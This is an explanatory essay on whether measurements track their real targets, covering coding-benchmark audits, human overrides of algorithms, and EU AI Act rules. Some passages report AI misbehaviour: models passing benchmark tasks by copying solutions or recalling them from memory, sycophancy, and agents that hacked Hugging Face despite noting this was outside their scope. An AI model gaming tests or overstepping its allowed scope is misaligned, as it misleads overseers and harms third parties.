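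That 68 per cent figure also shows how noisy human review is. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they would normally use, and standards may have changed since the projects accepted the original fixes. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after receiving comments, and METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code. The result is better read as a warning against assuming that an agent with a benchmark score of 60 per cent can finish 60 per cent of real problems alone.

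### When the test rejects correct work

Automated tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, chosen because one of the company's models often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, mostly tests that could reject a correct solution.

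Some tests were too narrow. One set imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description didn't mention, so an agent could fix the fault completely and still fail because it had named its function something else. Other tests were too broad. In one case, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

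The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI did not check. METR looked for the same kind of error in changes that had failed the tests, and found valid work in only one of 27 problems. Neither figure gives the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that looked suspicious, and METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

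A model that has seen the answer also has an advantage on a badly designed test. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter name that was missing from the description, and in its written reasoning the model mentioned the software release that introduced the parameter. A programmer who didn't know about that release would probably have failed.

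OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks, because only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound. Human reviewers judged that 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken mainly because their tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. AI agents helping with the audit put the figure at only 4.1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because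 some models were passing tasks by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Decoder suggested that it might have a strategic reason to criticise SWE-bench Verified. An independent audit would therefore be useful, though anyone can check the published examples. Together, the audits and METR's reviews show that a score can be wrong in either direction, because an agent may fail with good code or pass with code that nobody would use. The overall percentage does not show how often each happened.

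### More code, few more releases

Companies often judge AI by how much work people record while using it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to code), rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

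The later stages of production grew much less. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the number of projects rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. More new apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time to check 13. With AI, the team writes 28 changes, a rise of 180 per cent, but can release only 13, a rise of 30 per cent. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means extra AI work is a poor replacement for human work at the other stages.

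A manager who counted commits would conclude that AI had nearly tripled the team's output, while one who counted releases would see a modest improvement. Neither count measures what the software is worth to its users. Downloads come closer, but they may lag, and they miss programs that developers write for themselves or a single employer. The developers also chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may have been about to get busier anyway. Matching reduces that problem only to the extent that the data record the relevant differences.

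### What each check costs

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out records | Existing data | Poor prediction of the proxy | A wrong proxy |
| Discriminant-validity test | Existing data and a named alternative | A model that may be predicting the alternative | Alternatives that nobody named or recorded |
| Random sample with the target measured | Perhaps a few hundred direct measurements | The average gap between proxy and target | Errors in small groups, and the effects of using the system |
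| Expert review | Skilled people's time for every item | Faults that automated tests ignore | Anything the experts cannot see |
| Field trial | Time, and often thousands of people | Effects on the outcomes it measures | Rare or slow harms, and outcomes it does not measure |

An analyst with suitable records can run the discriminant-validity test in an afternoon. Expert review takes much more work. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems took at least 828 individual reviews, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430. Checking a random sample is often a good compromise, because the sample size needed depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the full dataset. The company with 100,000 tickets would need to make about the same number of phone calls if it had 10 million tickets.

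Only a field trial shows how using the system affects people. To test whether the programme helps patients, a hospital could randomly assign eligible patients to extra nursing care or ordinary care and compare their later hospital stays. But if the extra care reduced the share of patients with a hospital stay from 20 to 18 per cent, the hospital would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

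Trials can also contradict the benchmarks. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. The result is a little less surprising given the later finding that maintainers reject much of the code that passes the benchmark's tests.

Random assignment does not help if the trial measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o were field trials, but they relied partly on the same user ratings that the company had added to training. A trial that judged a customer-service assistant by the number of tickets closed would have the same fault, and someone would still have to call customers to find out whether their problems were solved.

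Trials are also slow, and the system may change before the results arrive. The newest model in METR's 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now about a year old. METR warns that later models might do better, but finding out would require paying for the maintainers' time again.

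## Can human overseers supply what the data leave out?

Tests on recorded data can miss whatever the data omit, but a person who handles each case may notice it. A doctor who knew that intensive care had kept asthma patients alive would reject a model's advice to send them home. This is the main argument for letting people override a system's recommendations.

A human override improves a decision only if the person has relevant information that the system lacks, recognises when that information should change the decision, and is free to act on it. Recognising when to override matters because departing from a correct recommendation does harm. Even a person who recognises this may not be free to act if an override takes extra work or exposes them to blame.

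Human overseers can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system even when available information shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova looked for both among child-welfare workers who had seen incorrect risk scores.

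### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

Workers at the Allegheny County hotline described earlier answered calls and decided which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the score for a child's risk of placement outside the home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", although a worker could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

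A software fault made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros for information that was on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones in 11,802 referrals in which workers had a choice.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
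| Other cases with a shown score of 11–15 | About 30% |

The workers took the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards. But they often recognised when a score was too low, and the investigations supported their judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted the family for services more than half the time if the score had been too low, and 15 per cent of the time otherwise.

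Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they treated overscored cases much like correctly scored ones, and they still investigated most of the cases wrongly shown as mandatory, though some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

The workers had heard the call and could open the records that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so new staff might not do as well. The study shows that people can catch faulty inputs, but not that they would improve on a correctly calculated score.

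### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a bail algorithm that was working as intended. They examined 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

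A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more people, not because she predicts their behaviour differently. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court appearance or been arrested again.

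The judge would have jailed some of those 80, so their outcomes are missing. As in the original bail prediction study, the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to estimate the missing rates from how misconduct varied between strict and lenient judges.

On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

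Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Weaker judges gave more weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well, and less to aggravating factors, such as a threat to other people, which did predict it.

Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates did not change significantly.

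Extra information does not guarantee better overrides. The study is less informative about what a judge might learn in a courtroom, because these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings were by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, so a judge had little chance to notice that a defendant's family had come to support him.

The estimates also depend on extrapolation. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. With less extrapolation, the estimated share was still at least 87 per cent. The judges may also have had other aims, although the law required them to consider only misconduct. Weighting offences by their social cost gave similar results.

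### Radiologists with extra information

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of extra information more directly, because they controlled what each person saw. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the patient's history added, some with AI predictions added and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers compared each reading with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

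Giving radiologists the patient's history brought their readings 4.0 per cent closer to the specialists' verdicts. Giving them the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Their estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. This helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

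According to the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray, considers the patient's history and puts the chance at 10 per cent. The AI responds to the same shadow and gives 50 per cent, which is four times the odds at the base rate. If the radiologist treats the AI's figure as new evidence, her estimate rises from 10 to 31 per cent. But she has already counted the shadow, so if the AI detected nothing else, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

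Giving the AI half weight would double her odds, which would still raise her estimate to 18 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues show that this kind of double counting can make an AI's help harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself.

The specialists who set the standard had also seen the patients' histories, so history may look somewhat more useful than it would in a comparison with the patients' true conditions, which often could not be established.

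### Why the results differ

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged hotline decisions against the correct score, while Angelova and colleagues judged bail decisions against what defendants later did. The hotline workers might look less impressive if a study tested whether they or the correct score better predicted what happened to the children.

The hotline errors were also easier to find, because a worker who opened a family's file could see earlier events that the software had counted as zero. A judge had to predict future behaviour, and if she wrongly jailed somebody, nothing that happened afterwards would reveal the mistake. The radiologists used the history well but had more trouble working out how much of the AI's evidence they had already taken into account.

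The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, so a lack of freedom does not explain their poor results. But a person's willingness to override an algorithm can change without any new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

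Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge might, for example, expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm had recommended it. Elections can have a similar influence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

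### A test for unrecorded expertise

Before deciding how much freedom to give its experts, an organisation could check whether they know anything useful that the model does not. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is not enough, because an expert may have valuable information and still make many other mistakes. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, instead compare experts' decisions on cases that the model cannot tell apart. If the experts add nothing to the recorded inputs, then

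P(outcome | inputs, expert's decision) = P(outcome | inputs)

Suppose a doctor decides whether to admit each of 100 patients to hospital. The patients form 50 pairs, and the two patients in each pair have identical charts. In 10 mixed pairs, one patient needed admission and the other did not. In the other 40, both needed the same decision. The table shows how many decisions were correct.

| | 20 patients in mixed pairs | 80 patients in other pairs | All 100 patients |
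|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10 | 76 | 86 |
| Doctor | 18 | 56 | 74 |

The algorithm must treat both patients in a pair alike, so it gets exactly one patient right in each mixed pair. The doctor admits one patient from each mixed pair and picks the right one in nine pairs out of ten.

The analyst tosses a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swaps the doctor's two decisions. Repeating this many times shows how well the doctor would have done if she had known nothing beyond the chart. Swaps matter only in the mixed pairs, where a swap turns two correct decisions into two mistakes or the reverse. She would get at least nine of the ten mixed pairs right by chance about 1 per cent of the time, so she was probably using information that isn't in the chart.

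A positive result lets the hospital conclude that any algorithm restricted to these inputs is missing something the doctor knows. It does not justify letting her overrule the algorithm whenever she disagrees, because that would reduce accuracy from 86 to 74 per cent. Relying on her only in the mixed pairs would raise accuracy to 94 per cent, but nobody knows in advance which pairs are mixed. The hospital could try to find out what she noticed and record it, or add her decision to the inputs of a new model.

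Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from a standard nine-input risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

Exact matches are rare in real data, so the test usually pairs patients who are similar. If their charts differ in ways that matter, the doctor may be responding to those differences, and the test can give a false positive. A negative result may only mean there were too few useful pairs. The analyst also needs an outcome for both members of each pair, which a court does not have for defendants it jailed.

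### Telling people what the model did not see

Software could tell overseers which information the model lacks, so that they know when to rely on their own. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues told participants that the AI used only the X-ray. Participants also saw fifty examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. They still double-counted the evidence, so the notice was not enough to prevent the error. The experiment cannot show whether the notice helped, because everyone received it.

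Giving people the missing information can help, as with the 4.0 per cent improvement from patient histories. But weaker judges gave too little weight to aggravating factors that the algorithm did not use, even though the bail reports displayed them. In a survey, stronger judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which factors to consider, though they did not test such training.

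A more specific warning might work better than a general one. Overseers of the pneumonia model, for example, could be told that earlier asthma patients had usually received intensive care. But someone would first have to discover this, and none of these studies tested such a warning.

Explaining a score could help or do harm. The hotline score came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records, which contained the correct information.

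Another option is to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most of their cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, depending on the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### Reviewing the work of language models

The hotline, bail and radiology studies all involved scores or probabilities, but a person overseeing a language model usually reads a draft or a code change and has to find any mistakes in it. If the model works as an agent, the reviewer may see only a log of its actions and be only partly informed, like the raters described earlier.

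Some evidence from earlier sections suggests that the same three conditions apply. METR's maintainers had relevant extra information because they knew what their projects needed. The novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* mostly did not recognise sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

These studies provide little evidence about routine oversight. METR asked the maintainers to review each change for a study, and they might read less carefully if they had to approve hundreds of changes in an ordinary job.

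### When corrections become training data

Developers can use overrides to train the next version of a system. If a doctor overrides a model because of something missing from the chart, her decision may contain information that the model could not have learned from the other records. This works only while she judges independently.

The 2018 method by De-Arteaga and colleagues adds experts' most consistent decisions to the training data. They used hotline records from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its score. After the launch, workers' decisions moved closer to the score. A model trained on those later decisions would partly learn from its own earlier output, and workers might agree only because they had all seen the same score.

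The test for unrecorded expertise also fails when doctors defer to the score. Two patients with identical charts receive the same score, so a doctor who always follows it makes the same decision for both. Swapping those decisions changes nothing, so the test cannot detect what she knows beyond the chart. A hospital could preserve evidence of this expertise by asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the score, at least in a random sample of cases.

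Weber and Taneja propose letting an AI agent do more without approval as its reviewer corrects a smaller share of its work, provided a person authorises each increase in autonomy. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Their pilot did not test how well human reviewers stay alert.

Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts a week, 20 of them with a serious fault. A new reviewer reads every draft and corrects all 20. Six months later the agent is no better, but the reviewer reads only a quarter of the drafts, corrects 5 and approves the rest unread. The correction rate has fallen from 20 to 5 per cent, so the agent appears to have improved. In Weber and Taneja's system, human approval counts as much as a correction in the training data, so the other 15 faulty drafts would become examples of good work.

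They recommend monitoring reviewers' attention with occasional seeded checks. For example, the company could add 20 drafts with known faults and see how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 5, or 25 per cent, then

estimated faults = corrections / share of seeded faults caught = 5 / 0.25 = 20

This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeded drafts, the true share could be from about 9 to 49 per cent. It also holds only if the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The company can seed only the kinds of fault it already knows about, so a reviewer could catch every one and still miss a factor that neither she nor the model can detect.

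## What should be shown before such a system is used?

If tests on recorded data and human reviewers can both miss an omission, someone has to decide what evidence a developer must produce before a system affects people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that "predictive optimisation" should be considered illegitimate by default. The term covers systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Critics currently have to show that such a system does harm, and the paper would instead require its developer to show that it does not.

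### Should a prediction decide at all?

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation and studied eight that were in use. Each used a questionable proxy. Facebook's suicide-prediction tool, for example, learned to predict whether somebody had assessed a user as high-risk, and a tool for spotting likely university dropouts might use enrolment the following autumn as its proxy.

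Better measurement would solve only part of this problem. A police force may want more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads, and a college may want several qualities in a student that no single outcome can represent. Social scientists also use proxies, but usually to describe groups, where some of the errors cancel out. When a lender or judge uses a proxy to decide one person's loan or bail, the full error affects that person.

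Missing data makes this harder. Like the banks mentioned earlier, the lender Upstart has selective labels, because it observes repayment only for the loans it makes. The Allegheny County risk score relies on public-service records, which contain less about families who pay for therapy privately. A widely used bail tool was trained on 1.5 million cases, but in some courts that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the training data, so the tool's thresholds led to too many people being detained.

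Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. The records also contain no drivers under 16, although the state now wants to license some. To fix both problems, the developers would have to collect new data, perhaps for years, which would cancel much of the savings that make prediction appealing.

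They do not object to every prediction, since a travel agency that wrongly guesses who might want a holiday does little harm. They want stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the system imposes a burden such as detention. They suggest alternatives, including simple published rules and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that the prediction may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

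The eight cases do not establish that every such system is faulty. Wang and colleagues chose consequential, well-documented ones, and all seven of their objections to a life-insurance tool rest on partial evidence, from similar systems or their own analysis. In the abstract of their 2024 version, they also drop "presumptively illegitimate" and say that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". But asking developers for evidence can be justified without proof that every system fails.

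### The case for using predictions

Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives have the same faults. A judge who decides without a score still reads the defendant's arrest record, and a manager who hires by instinct has learned from the same flawed performance ratings. Fixed rules have problems too. Wang and colleagues summarise an argument by Johnson and Zhang that officials rarely define the goals of such rules precisely or test whether the rules meet them, and that organised groups can get their favoured categories added to the rules.

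An algorithm at least has a written label, which outsiders can question. Changing the label reduced the racial disparity in the health-cost algorithm, and nobody can retrain judges that way. Wang and colleagues agree that formal systems make discrimination easier to see. Human judgement may also be worse than an algorithm's, as it was for most of the bail judges who could override one.

Kleinberg and others also argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, and the umbrella will not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this. For example, two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city, but extra tutoring would help only the first.

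The defenders are right to insist on comparing the system with whatever the organisation would do otherwise. But an algorithm that outsiders could audit in principle offers little protection if its owner refuses them access, and the health-cost study relied on unusual access. One bad label can also affect every hospital that buys the score, whereas individual doctors make different mistakes.

People still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Wang and colleagues would keep the system out of use, while a defender might point out that the existing procedure has no evidence behind it either. A cautious trial seems reasonable when the system offers people something extra and the organisation can correct its mistakes, but it is much harder to justify when a mistake puts someone in jail.

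### Would simpler measures and narrower systems help?

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, proposes changing how developers build AI systems. In an October 2026 article, published by The Korea Times as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he argues that AI companies train their models relentlessly on imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and that the models then learn to cheat, flatter people and sound overconfident. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents noted that the attack was outside their intended scope but continued, partly because the task seemed impossible otherwise.

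Acemoglu suspects that general-purpose models make this worse. Companies keep adjusting the same model for coding, law and mathematics, so training for one task may distort its behaviour on others. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure, because the models are opaque. He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining each system to a clearly defined field. If a model does only legal work, he argues, training it to score well there should not cause wider problems.

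However, the health-cost algorithm was already narrow. It predicted one simple number for one purpose, and its failure did not depend on anyone gaming that number. A simpler measure can even leave more out. Restricting a system to one field does not guarantee that it works well there either. The legal model described earlier lost accuracy on legal questions as training raised its score.

Acemoglu's proposal still helps with the problem he describes, because a faulty legal model that can only draft contracts cannot hack another company. A narrow system is also easier to check, since its developer can state what it is for and look for a better record of that one thing, though somebody still has to choose the right target.

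### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that affect jobs, credit and public benefits. The wording below comes from the European Commission's texts of *Article 10* and *Article 14*, both as amended to 27 July 2026, and the published text of *Article 15*.

| Provision | Official wording | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(d) | Developers must formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent" | What evidence would support an assumption |
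| Article 10(2)(h) | "the identification of relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" | When a gap is serious enough to count |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Whether they know anything useful that the system lacks |
| Article 15(1) | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Whether accuracy refers to the proxy or the target |

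Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, a system's instructions must include its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Two provisions deal with feedback loops. Article 10(2)(f) requires developers to examine data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 15, in the Act as adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Neither provision includes a method for detecting a loop when the records omit the system's effect on people. For example, a hospital might send asthma patients to intensive care because of a system's score, then train the next version on their good outcomes without any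 record that the score led to that care.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the amendments and cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance.

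The Omnibus also makes it easier to check whether a system treats groups differently, which often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other systems, subject to strict safeguards.

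### Does the law ask about the target or only about accuracy?

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) finds that existing rules cover both. Article 10(2)(d) of the EU AI Act concerns what the data mean, and therefore the target. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology goes further by discussing construct validity and proxies for qualities such as honesty, but it is voluntary.

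The Act requires a developer to formulate assumptions but does not specify what would justify relying on them. The developer of the health-cost algorithm could have written that costs represent need, reported accurate cost predictions and let doctors override the scores. A regulator might object under Article 10(3), which requires data to be relevant to the system's purpose, but the article does not specify what evidence would show whether they are.

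Mukundan and colleagues explain why accuracy cannot settle it. Let o stand for everything in the records and z for something they omit, such as need. Any account of how the two fit together has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

We can learn p(o) from the records, but without further assumptions they don't constrain q, which connects the records to need. Suppose a health department records 100 infections. Doctors may have detected half of 200 infections or a tenth of 1,000. Both possibilities fit the records, so the department needs other evidence, such as tests on a random sample of people.

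Mukundan and colleagues therefore propose a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that an institution relies on. For example, an employer might predict which applicants will stay for a year, describe those with low scores as lacking diligence, and reject them. The employer is then making separate claims about retention, about character and about the benefits of rejecting these people, and good predictions of retention support only the first.

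An assessor could reach four conclusions:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim makes sense but lacks evidence, the institution must find evidence, narrow the use or hold back.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may use the system only in that way, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

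Some systems could meet this standard. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and the software's results can be checked against specialists' judgements. The software would still need testing in each clinic that wanted to rely on it. By contrast, the Act already bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble refers to the weak science behind such systems, so the law can restrict a use partly because the inference is unreliable.

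The Validity Case is untested. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to find out whether assessors using it would reach consistent conclusions and whether it would improve decisions, and they warn that a completed template proves nothing. The Validity Case could also become expensive paperwork. To limit the burden in health research, Adebamowo and colleagues suggest requiring a full review only for certain claims, such as those about particular groups or clinical use. They would also check whether the data still represent people adequately at the time of use, because the meaning of a category may have changed since the data were collected.

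### An evidence file for one invented system

The following file is an illustration, not a legal standard. Suppose a city council can offer extra housing support, such as debt advice and help with rent, to 500 households a year. It wants to rank the 20,000 tenants on its register, one per household, by their predicted chance of facing an eviction case. In the EU, the council would probably have to treat the ranking system as high-risk.

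**Target:** losing a home against one's will when support could have prevented it.

**Proxy:** an eviction case in the court records within the next 12 months.

**Permitted use:** offering support. The council may not share the scores with landlords.

| Known omission | Who is affected | Check made | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced moves without a court case | Tenants without a written lease, who look safer than they are | A year's follow-up of 2,000 tenants | In any group, court cases precede fewer than 70% of forced moves |
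| How readily a landlord sues over late rent | Tenants whose landlords rarely sue, who may lose places to others | Comparison of court cases with later moves, by landlord | Tenants of the landlords who sue most get over twice as many places as their share of forced moves would justify |
| Help that prevented an earlier eviction | Tenants who kept their homes only because of that help | Council support added to the records; help from relatives still missing | Forced moves rise among tenants who lose support because of a low score |
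| People missing from the register | Lodgers and subtenants, who get no score | Comparison with a homelessness charity's cases | The council stops accepting referrals from outside the ranking |
| Whether support would work | Tenants who would benefit most but do not rank highest | None yet; a trial has started | The trial shows no benefit after two years |

For the first check, the council followed 1,000 tenants with a written lease and 1,000 without one. Of the tenants with a written lease, 60 had to move against their will, 48 of them (80 per cent) after a court case. Of those without one, 120 had to move, but only 36 (30 per cent) after a court case. Because tenants without a written lease lost their homes twice as often but had fewer court cases, even a system that predicted court cases perfectly would tend to rank their risk of losing their homes too low.

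The council could not trace another 20 people in each group, whom it had counted as staying in their homes. If all 20 with a written lease had lost their homes and none of the other 20 had, the totals would be 80 tenants with a written lease and 120 without one. Tenants without a written lease would still be at greater risk.

This result meets the first condition for withdrawal, so the council stops ranking tenants without a written lease. At the rate in the sample, about 480 of the 4,000 such tenants on the register will have to move each year, compared with 960 of the 16,000 with a lease. Tenants without a lease are therefore a third of those expected to move, and the council reserves a third of its places, 167, for them. Caseworkers check who qualifies, and if more qualify than there are places, the council chooses among them by lottery.

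That leaves 333 places for tenants with a lease. The 233 highest-ranked households get support automatically, and a lottery allocates the other 100 places among the next 200. After two years the council can compare 200 households that received support with 200 similar ones that did not. If support reduced forced moves from 20 to 10 per cent, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, though it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The council decides in advance that an unclear result will count against the ranking.

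The trial also helps with the feedback loop. Households that receive support may avoid court because of it, and a new model trained on their records would then rate similar households as low risk. Households left out by the lottery show what happens without support, at least near the cut-off. The council has no such comparison for the highest-ranked households.

The file names an official who can suspend the ranking and must then reconsider the tenants turned away because of it. A tenant can ask for a review by pointing to something missing from the records, such as a landlord's threat to change the locks, without having to prove that an eviction would follow.
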